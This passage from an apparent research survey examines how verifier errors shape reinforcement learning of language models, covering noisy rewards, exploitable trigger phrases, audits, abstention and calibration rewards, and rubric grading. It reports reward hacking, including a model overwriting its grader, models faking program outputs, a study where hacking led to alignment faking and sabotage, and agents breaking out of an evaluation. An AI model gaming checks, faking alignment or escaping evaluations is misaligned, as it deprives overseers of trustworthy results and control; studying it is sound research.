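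For the rule-based checker on MATH-500, J is 1 − 0 − 0.104, or about 0.90. For the language-model verifier, it is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.50. In the earlier example with three responses, where only B is correct and its probability is 0.3, the gradient on B's logit falls from 0.21 to 0.19 with the checker and to 0.11 with the language-model verifier. The reward is useless when J is 0 and trains the model to give wrong answers when J is negative.

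GRPO adds a complication because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of a correct response then exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. They predict that random errors change the speed of learning but not where it ends. To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write Python programs and flipped the test verdicts at chosen rates. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, it solved:

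| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The turning point is at J = 0, which matches the theory. The runs were too short to test whether noisy training eventually catches up.

In the two runs with J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to the speed of convergence late in training, but that part of their theory predicts that the run with false positives would do better. The factor σ explains the result better. When the model is right 12.8% of the time, rejecting 70% of its correct programs leaves almost all rewards at 0, so σ is 0.19 and J/σ is 1.56. Accepting 70% of its wrong programs instead raises σ to 0.44 and lowers J/σ to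 0.68.

Models can sometimes tolerate a lot of noise in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi report a test in which researchers flipped every reward on 40% of the questions, so that J was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. This result probably overstates how well training copes with errors, since a related Qwen model gained 21 points on the same benchmark from random rewards.

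Other tests found more harm. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. In another study, flipping the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A third study, with a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, found losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The penalty can make the loss permanent. Rad and colleagues show that training with the penalty settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference model, and a smaller J moves that point closer to the reference model.

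### Errors a model can learn to trigger

The formula for J assumes that error rates stay fixed during training. They don't if the errors depend on what the model writes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they could always compute the true answer. They added one kind of error at a time to a perfect verifier, trained two models for 500 steps, and measured accuracy on new sums:

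| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
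| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

A verifier that rejected a particular format did little damage, because the models learned to avoid that format. Even a verifier that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo repeated English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify the text.

The two trigger words did far more harm, although the false-positive rate for "python" was very low at first. A response with the word always earned a reward, while a real attempt at the problem earned one only about one time in five, so the model used the word more and more until the verifier accepted almost everything. By then J was close to zero, and learning stopped.

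By then, models rewarded for "Certainly" were putting the word in front of their ordinary working, so they kept what skill they had. Models rewarded for "python" wrote a program and then made up its output, because they couldn't run it. One made-up result was −33.054 for a sum that equals 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases as triggers. Two measurements taken before training largely predicted the outcome. One was how often the phrase appeared. The other was its conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the phrase would get from a perfect verifier. It is positive if those responses are right more often than others. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

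| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

When the verifier wrongly rewards a phrase that usually appears in correct work, the phrase spreads along with that work, and accuracy levels off early. The dangerous case is a common phrase that usually appears in bad work. When "reason step by" earned a reward, the model repeated the prompt's instructions instead of solving the sum. If such a phrase is rare, it tends to disappear before the model can exploit it, because the rewards for correct answers make it less frequent.

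A model also has to produce the trigger for the verifier's error to affect it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" in this task, so that error had no effect on it. When "python" was rewarded only half the time, neither model in the main experiment came to rely on it, probably because correct answers soon earned more reward.

These results make it hard to judge a verifier by its error rate. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses only above the true value, or only below it, the verifier initially made fewer errors than one that accepted near misses on both sides. But training ended worse, perhaps because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

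Language-model judges have triggers of this kind that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another study, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

Some false positives are harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Zhang trained models from three families on programming problems with weak tests. Training reward was about 8 points higher than with stricter tests, but accuracy on other problems was almost the same. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, yet the share of false positives did not grow during training. The bugs were probably tied to individual problems, so the models had no general trick to learn from them.

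### When reward rises and correctness falls

Rising reward with falling correctness is the usual sign of reward hacking. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when it happens. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The average reward is p, while the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). A small training step changes that share by

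$$(1-q)\,\Delta p-p\,\Delta q$$

Correctness falls if the number of accepted hacks rises by more than the total number of accepted responses. For example, suppose the verifier initially accepts 60% of responses and 30% of those are hacks, so correctness is 42%. If acceptance rises to 70% and the hacked share of accepted responses rises to 35%, correctness improves to 45.5%. If the hacked share rises to 45% instead, correctness drops to 38.5%.

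Whether hacks become more likely relative to correct responses depends partly on which are more common at the start. Suppose a model gives a correct answer with probability 0.1, a hack with probability 0.3, and a wrong answer with probability 0.6, and the verifier rejects only the wrong answer. The correct answer and the hack both earn the full reward, but training raises the hack's probability faster because the hack is more common, as with the two correct solutions in the earlier example. If training follows the gradient in small steps, the probability of the correct answer first rises to about 0.125 as the rejected answer becomes less likely, then falls towards zero as the hack replaces it. The reward rises throughout. If the two starting probabilities are swapped, the hack's probability falls towards zero instead.

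In a language model, all responses share parameters, so frequency isn't the only factor. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probability of giving a correct, a hacked and a rejected response. Moya and colleagues prove that the odds of a hack among accepted responses grow when

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0$$

The second term is never negative and grows with q, because common hacks contribute more to the reward gradient. The first term measures whether a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones. If this term is negative enough, it can stop hacks from spreading.

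### Why the training record can't reveal it

Moya and colleagues prove that the records of a training run alone cannot guarantee that hacks are detected, even if they contain every prompt, response, reward and gradient. Two possible worlds could have the same verifier, with every response it accepts correct in one world and some of them hacks in the other. The rewards would be the same in both worlds, so the updates, later responses and records would be the same too. An alarm based only on the records would therefore sound in both worlds or in neither.

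The same reasoning rules out reliable repair. If either of two groups of accepted responses could be the correct one, the records can't show which group to suppress. A KL penalty has the same limitation because it doesn't depend on which accepted responses are right.

The proof applies to methods whose only information about the task is the verifier's verdicts. A programmer who notices that the code handles only the tested inputs has outside knowledge of what the program should do, and so does a second language model that can interpret the assignment. Monitoring can therefore work in practice, but it needs information about correctness from a source other than the verifier.

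### Audits of accepted responses

Moya and colleagues propose getting that information from audits, which establish whether an accepted response is really correct. Their method, projected audit correction, changes the training direction to

$$g-\lambda\,h_\perp$$

Here g is the gradient of the reward, and h is the gradient of the probability of an audited hack. The vector h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to g, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Because h⊥ has no component along g, the correction doesn't slow the growth in acceptance. Any probability it removes from hacks must therefore go to correct responses.

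The correction reduces hacking only if it is strong enough. In the example with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the hacked share of accepted responses starts to fall when λ exceeds 0.87, but the probability of a hack falls only when λ exceeds 7.6.

They tested the method by training Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected responses.

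| Training | Correct responses on new problems |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.2% |
| GRPO with audits of a quarter of accepted responses | 95.2% |
| GRPO with audits of all accepted responses | 97.2% |

The verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses from the model trained without audits, so the reward gave no hint of failure.

This test was favourable because there was one obvious hack, the model had already learned it, and audits were free and accurate. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, a fixed verifier with no false negatives, and audits that cover every hack the model produces. The experiment suggests that partial coverage can be enough when the hacks are similar.

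The number of audits needed could be the main obstacle in large runs. If the verifier had accepted half of R1-Zero's 5.3 million training responses, checking a quarter of the accepted ones would have required about 660,000 audits. A real run might need far fewer, but nobody has yet shown how many.

### Reward hacking in code and in production training

Programming gives models more ways to cheat, because a model that can edit files may be able to change the tests. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, could overwrite the program that graded it. It eventually did so in 99.9% of its responses and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Its first attempts to overwrite the grader failed, and it went back to trying to solve the problems for a while before cheating became dominant. This pattern was most common when the model could rarely earn rewards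 by solving problems.

Models can also learn to cheat from example solutions. In another experiment, six models first imitated a set of solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their performance stalled.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied the wider consequences of cheating in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage when it worked as a coding agent.

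Safety training with ordinary chat prompts corrected the model's behaviour in chat but not in agentic tasks. More varied safety training worked better. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also worked better, preventing the wider effects even though the model still learned to cheat. The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so the study shows what reward hacking can lead to but doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces it.

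METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that had broken out of a security evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to find out how it was scored.

### Other remedies

If errors are random and their rates are known, developers can correct the gradient. Cai, Wang and colleagues propose a method that needs only the false-negative rate b. It multiplies the gradient of an accepted response by b and that of a rejected one by b − 1. For the rule-based checker with b = 0.104, these weights are +0.104 and −0.896. A correct response gets an average weight of 0.896 × 0.104 − 0.104 × 0.896 = 0. A wrong response, which this checker always rejects, gets −0.896, so the model learns by making wrong responses less likely.

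To estimate b during training, they had a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. They compared this correction with simpler rewards on six mathematics benchmarks, with these average accuracies:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3% | 25.2% | 12.6% |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6% | 41.1% | 15.9% |
| Language-model judge | 27.0% | 29.6% | 8.7% |
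| Checker, with rejected answers rechecked | 30.1% | 39.3% | 14.1% |
| Checker, with corrected gradient | 33.7% | 43.1% | 17.3% |

Rechecking rejected answers lowered accuracy for all three models, although it was expected to reduce false negatives. The small model that did the rechecking may have accepted too many wrong answers. Correcting the gradient gained about 2 points over the plain checker. Gupta and Joshi point out that such corrections failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, and that nobody has tested them against errors a model can learn to trigger.

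A more accurate verifier may help less than expected. One trained verifier classified answers far better than Math-Verify but improved the model trained with it by only 0.8 points. Retraining a judge on known trigger phrases prevented all eight collapses in one set of experiments, but a new search still found phrases that fooled it 9% to 31% of the time.

Repairing the tests often takes less work. Zhang found that sampling 16 programs per problem could predict where weak tests would reward bugs. Fixing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the undeserved reward. In a separate study of agents that use software tools, securing the graders cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without lowering task success.

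Using a perfect verifier occasionally can also help when one exists but is too resource-intensive to run at every step. Egashira and colleagues found that using one every tenth step was enough to overcome the early plateau caused by the trigger word "Certainly". With "python", they needed it every second step to prevent collapse. In most cases the models kept writing the trigger word but also learned to answer correctly.

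## What a correct-answer check leaves out, 2025–2026

Even a perfect verifier would reward only what it checks, which in most of the mathematics training described so far is the final answer. People also want a model to reason validly and to admit when it doesn't know something, and they ask it for essays and advice that have no answer key. Developers can add some of these aims to the reward, but not all.

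### Guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Under the usual grading, a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guessed the birthdays of 365 strangers would average one right and 364 wrong, which would rank it above a model that answered "I don't know" every time. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

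Incorrect proofs rarely include an admission of failure either. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 expert judges grade 5,062 proofs by six models. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and OpenAI's o3 produced 109 of those.

Some school examinations discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose the same for language models, with the rule stated in the prompt. The model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t). The expected score of an answer is then

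$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rule works out as follows:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | Abstain |

### Training a model to abstain

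An earlier team had used this rule as a training reward, with a different threshold for each prompt, but its model abstained about equally often at every threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If four of eight responses abstain and the other four are wrong, the rewards are 0 and −1 at t = 0.5, and 0 and −9 at t = 0.9. After the division, the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It affects the advantages only in groups that also contain a correct answer, and these were rare.

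Dropping the division gives advantages of ±0.5 at t = 0.5 and ±4.5 at t = 0.9. This restores the difference, but prompts with high thresholds can dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply every reward by (1−t)ᵇ and raise b from 0 to 1 during training. The factor is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it doesn't change when answering raises the expected reward.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on mathematics and general-knowledge questions and tested on eight benchmarks. As the confidence threshold for answering rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Wrong answers fell from roughly 26% of all questions to 10%, but correct ones also fell, from 55% to 41%. The model responded to the threshold, but its 81% accuracy was well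 short of the required 90%, so it must still have overestimated its chances on many questions.

A reward for abstaining can also stop a model from learning to solve problems. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error. Subtracting c from each reward and dividing by 1−c turns this into the rule above with t = c. If c is 0.4, a model that solves 20% of problems early in training gets a higher average reward by abstaining. Training then makes attempts rarer, and without attempts the model can't improve. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with an ordinary policy gradient at c = 0.4 ended up abstaining on every training problem.

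Their remedy is to maximise

$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\,\log(1-p_E)$$

where p_S is the probability of success and p_E the probability of an error. Suppose that a model abstains 98% of the time and succeeds and errs 1% of the time each. With three logits for the three outcomes and c = 0.4, the expected reward has a gradient of 0.006 on the success logit, while the new objective has a gradient of 0.594. The logarithm keeps the gradient large when successes are rare, although the trainer still has to sample one to make use of it.

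On recent AIME problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way made errors on 79.1% of attempts when told to always answer and on 8.9% when told to be careful. Its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower in the careful setting. The model could evidently distinguish most of the problems it would fail from those it might solve, but the usual reward provides no incentive to act on the difference.

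In Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game, a fallback reward of 0.5 even raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that the reward led the model into safer positions from which it could still win. They did not test coding agents or other long tasks, where a safe fallback may be harder to define.

### Stating a confidence

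A model can also report how likely its answer is to be right and leave the decision to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

$$R=C-(q-C)^2$$

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

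$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the best confidence to state is q = p, which makes the last term zero. The average reward is then p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, and claiming certainty gives 0.20.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic loss, another standard measure of forecasts, also fails. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would receive 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, which is less than the 0 a model would receive for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.

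Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, after removing some of the passages that contained the answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
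| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model's confidence less reliable on unfamiliar tasks, while RLCR made it more reliable with almost no loss of accuracy. RLCR's calibration error of 0.21 is still large. A low calibration error also isn't enough to make confidence useful, since a model that was right 62% of the time and gave every answer 62% confidence would have an error near zero. A better test is how often a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA, RLCR scored 69% on this test, while the model rewarded only for correct answers scored 50%, the level of chance. After a similar run on mathematics, RLCR scored 67%, while a separate network trained to predict correctness scored 78%.

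### Right answers from invalid steps

A well-calibrated model can still reach correct answers by bad reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people checked 117 correct answers to olympiad-type problems and found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of them. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) reports a similar mismatch and suggests that training on final answers causes it. The gap varies widely between models. Dekoninck and colleagues found that o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer accuracy on one benchmark, but requiring a valid proof lowered o3's score by almost 30% and Gemini's by only 8%.

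None of these three studies compares a model before and after reward training, so they can't establish the cause. Kim, Wang and colleagues (*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, 2026) made that comparison using chess, where a strong program can check each claim in an analysis. They first taught an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate analyses that list several moves, estimate the chance of winning after each, and recommend one. They then trained it further with GRPO, rewarding either the move alone or both the move and the accuracy of the analysis.

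| Training | Best move chosen | Average error in stated win rates | Recommended move is the one rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Reward for the move | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Reward for the move and the analysis | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |

Accuracy more than doubled when training rewarded only the move, but the analysis got worse. In over a quarter of positions, the model recommended a move other than the one it had rated highest. Adding the second reward repaired the analysis without lowering accuracy. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern on GSM8K.

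Reasoning can deteriorate partly because the model may not need it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at different points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. They also tested whether a second model could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. During answer-only training of a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks, the reasoning came to affect the answer less on 19 tasks, and the second model became less able to work out the answer from it on 17. On tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well.

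Neither measure fell on most tasks, so the results don't show that answer-only training usually damages reasoning. Both measures reliably improved on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, perhaps because the model had to work through those tasks to solve them. Adding rewards for the two measures improved both without changing accuracy.

Gupta and Joshi describe a related shortcut in a logic test. The models were supposed to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels they predicted for particular cases. On up to 74% of the hard problems, one reward-trained model listed the labels case by case instead of finding a rule.

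Someone who only needs the final answer may not care how a model found it. Invalid steps matter when someone needs the proof itself, when a student wants to learn from the solution, or when people read the reasoning to check what a model is doing.

### Rewards for steps and proofs

The chess experiment and Uesato and colleagues' earlier work on GSM8K make a good case for rewarding steps. But Kim and colleagues had a program that could check each claim and a model that wrote its claims in a fixed format. *VeriLogic* (2026) applies similar checks to logic problems, with separate rewards for the final answer, the judgement reached on each line of reasoning, and a proof that a program can test. A correct judgement with a failed proof gets credit only for the judgement. The program still doesn't check every sentence the model writes.

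For ordinary mathematical text, another language model usually has to judge the steps, and a correct final answer can mislead it. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took solutions with correct answers and damaged the reasoning by shuffling the steps, deleting an essential one, removing a premise from the problem or making the argument circular. One circular solution claimed that the number of trucks in a collection had to be 20 because of a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks and said it contained an equation that was not there.

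The best of nine models, Claude Fable 5, detected 83.4% of the spoiled solutions, and GPT-5 detected 51.6%, although all nine solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. Models trained to grade steps made similar mistakes. On an easier set of problems, people could solve 80.8% themselves and detected 74.5% of the flaws. Whether a missing step makes a solution wrong is partly a matter of convention, and people did little better than chance on those cases. But altering the final answer inside open models often reversed their verdict on the reasoning, which is direct evidence that the answer influenced the grade.

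A model trained on such grades can exploit these weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which 43% of the reward gained by training on step grades disappeared when researchers rephrased the responses. The model had learned both better reasoning and a style that earned higher grades.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) nonetheless trained a strong proof-writing model on a language model's grades. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if sound with minor errors, and 0 if seriously flawed, and the grading model, or verifier, was trained to predict their scores. This reward had the same gap as a correct-answer check, because the verifier could earn full reward by giving the right score while inventing the flaws that justified it. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check whether the reported flaws were real, and multiplied the verifier's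 reward by that grader's score.

The proof-writing model also had to grade its own work. Its reward was

$$R=0.76\,R_{\text{proof}}+0.24\,R_{\text{self-assessment}}$$

provided that it used the right format. If a proof deserves 0, an honest and well-justified self-assessment earns 0.24, while claiming that the proof is perfect earns nothing. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. The model therefore gains something by admitting an error, but much more by correcting it.

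Using a large search over candidate proofs, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The search started from 64 proofs of each problem and checked each one 64 times. Mathematicians graded the proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier used in training. But the search contributed to the scores, and the results don't show how much the reward contributed.

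Formal proof checking does not need a judge. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can verify, a proof passes only if every step follows from the rules. In 2025, models found such proofs much harder to produce than ordinary ones. Dekoninck and colleagues report that the best publicly available formal model solved less than 19% of a set of Putnam problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in ordinary language, solved almost 83% of a sample. AI systems have since written formal proofs of far harder theorems, so the difficulty of producing them is no longer the main objection to formal checking.

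The remaining weakness is that Lean can verify that a proof establishes the formal statement but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five benchmarks, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. A system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them was right in 84.5% of the cases it accepted. Formal checking therefore works best when experts have reviewed the statement, and it can't help with an essay.

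### Tasks without an answer key

For essays, advice and plans, a common substitute for the answer key is a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. A judge model decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the share of points earned:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here w_k is the number of points for criterion k, and c_k is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Suppose someone asks whether to sign a lease. The rubric gives 3 points for noticing a clause that lets the landlord raise the rent, 2 for suggesting a change to the clause, and 1 for plain language. A response in plain language that notices the clause but suggests no change earns 4 points out of 6, for a score of 0.67. A response that meets all three criteria scores 1 even if it gives false legal advice on another point, because no criterion covers it.

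Each substitute for an answer key depends on an assumption that the key had made unnecessary:

| Reward | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Points on a rubric | The criteria cover what matters and have suitable weights |
| A judge model's overall score | The judge prefers better responses, including kinds it has not seen before |
| Agreement with the model's own most common answer | The most common answer is usually right |
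| The probability the model gives to a reference answer | Better reasoning makes the reference answer more probable |

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) provides some evidence on how well rubrics work. It examines ProofGrader, an automatic grader that scored 10.8% of solutions over a point too high and 12.2% over a point too low. These errors roughly balanced, but ProofGrader tended to give too much credit to solutions whose sections and lemmas mirrored the rubric, and to polished arguments with invalid steps. The errors would not stay balanced in training, because a model can learn to write in the style that earns too much credit.

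Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the verdicts of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes, because the models made the same mistakes. They also cite a verifier without an answer key that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a strong model's. Judges can also be fooled, as the previous section described.

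Rubrics can also bring back the incentive to guess. Of the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues surveyed, only WildBench, where a language model grades responses from 1 to 10, could give credit for abstaining. They point out that its instructions may lead the grader to score "I don't know" below a fair response with invented facts.

Proofs are easier to grade consistently than essays or research ideas because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid. When two of Dekoninck and colleagues' judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. Two competent readers can disagree about an essay without either being wrong. In open research, even experts may not know for years whether an idea was good, so a judge has to score how promising it looks. Training on that score could favour proposals that resemble past successes over unusual ones that would have worked.

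### Goals wider than the metric

Rewards for calibration and valid steps add clear, measurable goals that the original reward formula left out. Developers have to decide how much each goal counts, as Shao and colleagues did with their weights of 0.76 and 0.24.

Some goals have no adequate measure. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a statement by Terence Tao and others. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They also argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. A proof can be correct in every step yet leave readers unable to explain why the theorem is true or to use the idea elsewhere.

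Solved problems also have value of their own. A faster algorithm saves time whether or not anyone understands the proof that it works, and results that rest on a conjecture become theorems once someone proves the conjecture. Valuing solutions conflicts with valuing understanding only if pursuing solutions reduces understanding. That could happen if mathematicians learn mainly by struggling with open problems and stop working on them once a machine has found the answer. But a machine's proof could also give them something new to study. Counting solved problems can't show which effect is larger. Testing whether readers can apply a proof's ideas to a new problem would measure part of understanding, but it would be slow, and developers could train a model to produce explanations that raise test scores without conveying much else.

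Other goals can be measured, but people disagree about them, and better data on preferences would not settle whose preference should count. Suppose that 60% of users prefer blunt advice and 40% prefer gentle advice, and the reward is 1 when a user gets the preferred style and 0 otherwise. A model that can't tell the users apart earns an average of 0.60 by always being blunt, but only 0.52 by being blunt 60% of the time. Maximising the average reward therefore means the minority never gets the style it prefers, and a preference model trained on everyone's pooled choices can have the same effect.

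When each user gets a separate answer, a setting in the prompt can avoid the dispute. For example, a doctor can set the confidence threshold to 0.9 and a quiz player can set it to 0. This doesn't work for decisions that affect everyone, such as which requests a public service should refuse.

An average can also hide rare but serious harm, even when everyone agrees the harm is bad. Suppose model A gives a helpful answer 95% of the time and never causes serious harm, while model B is helpful 96% of the time but recommends a dangerous drug dose in one answer out of 10,000. With a reward of 1 for a helpful answer and 0 for anything else, B scores higher. The ranking reverses only if the penalty for a dangerous answer is more than 100 times the reward for a helpful one. A confidence threshold doesn't solve this, because it applies the same penalty to a wrong birthday and a wrong dose.

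A large penalty is also hard to use in training, because the model has to produce the harmful answer before the penalty can take effect. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary responses from model B for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous dose. Tests that focus on drug questions would find the fault much sooner. Developers can also set a separate limit on the rate of such errors, so that a higher average score cannot make up for them.
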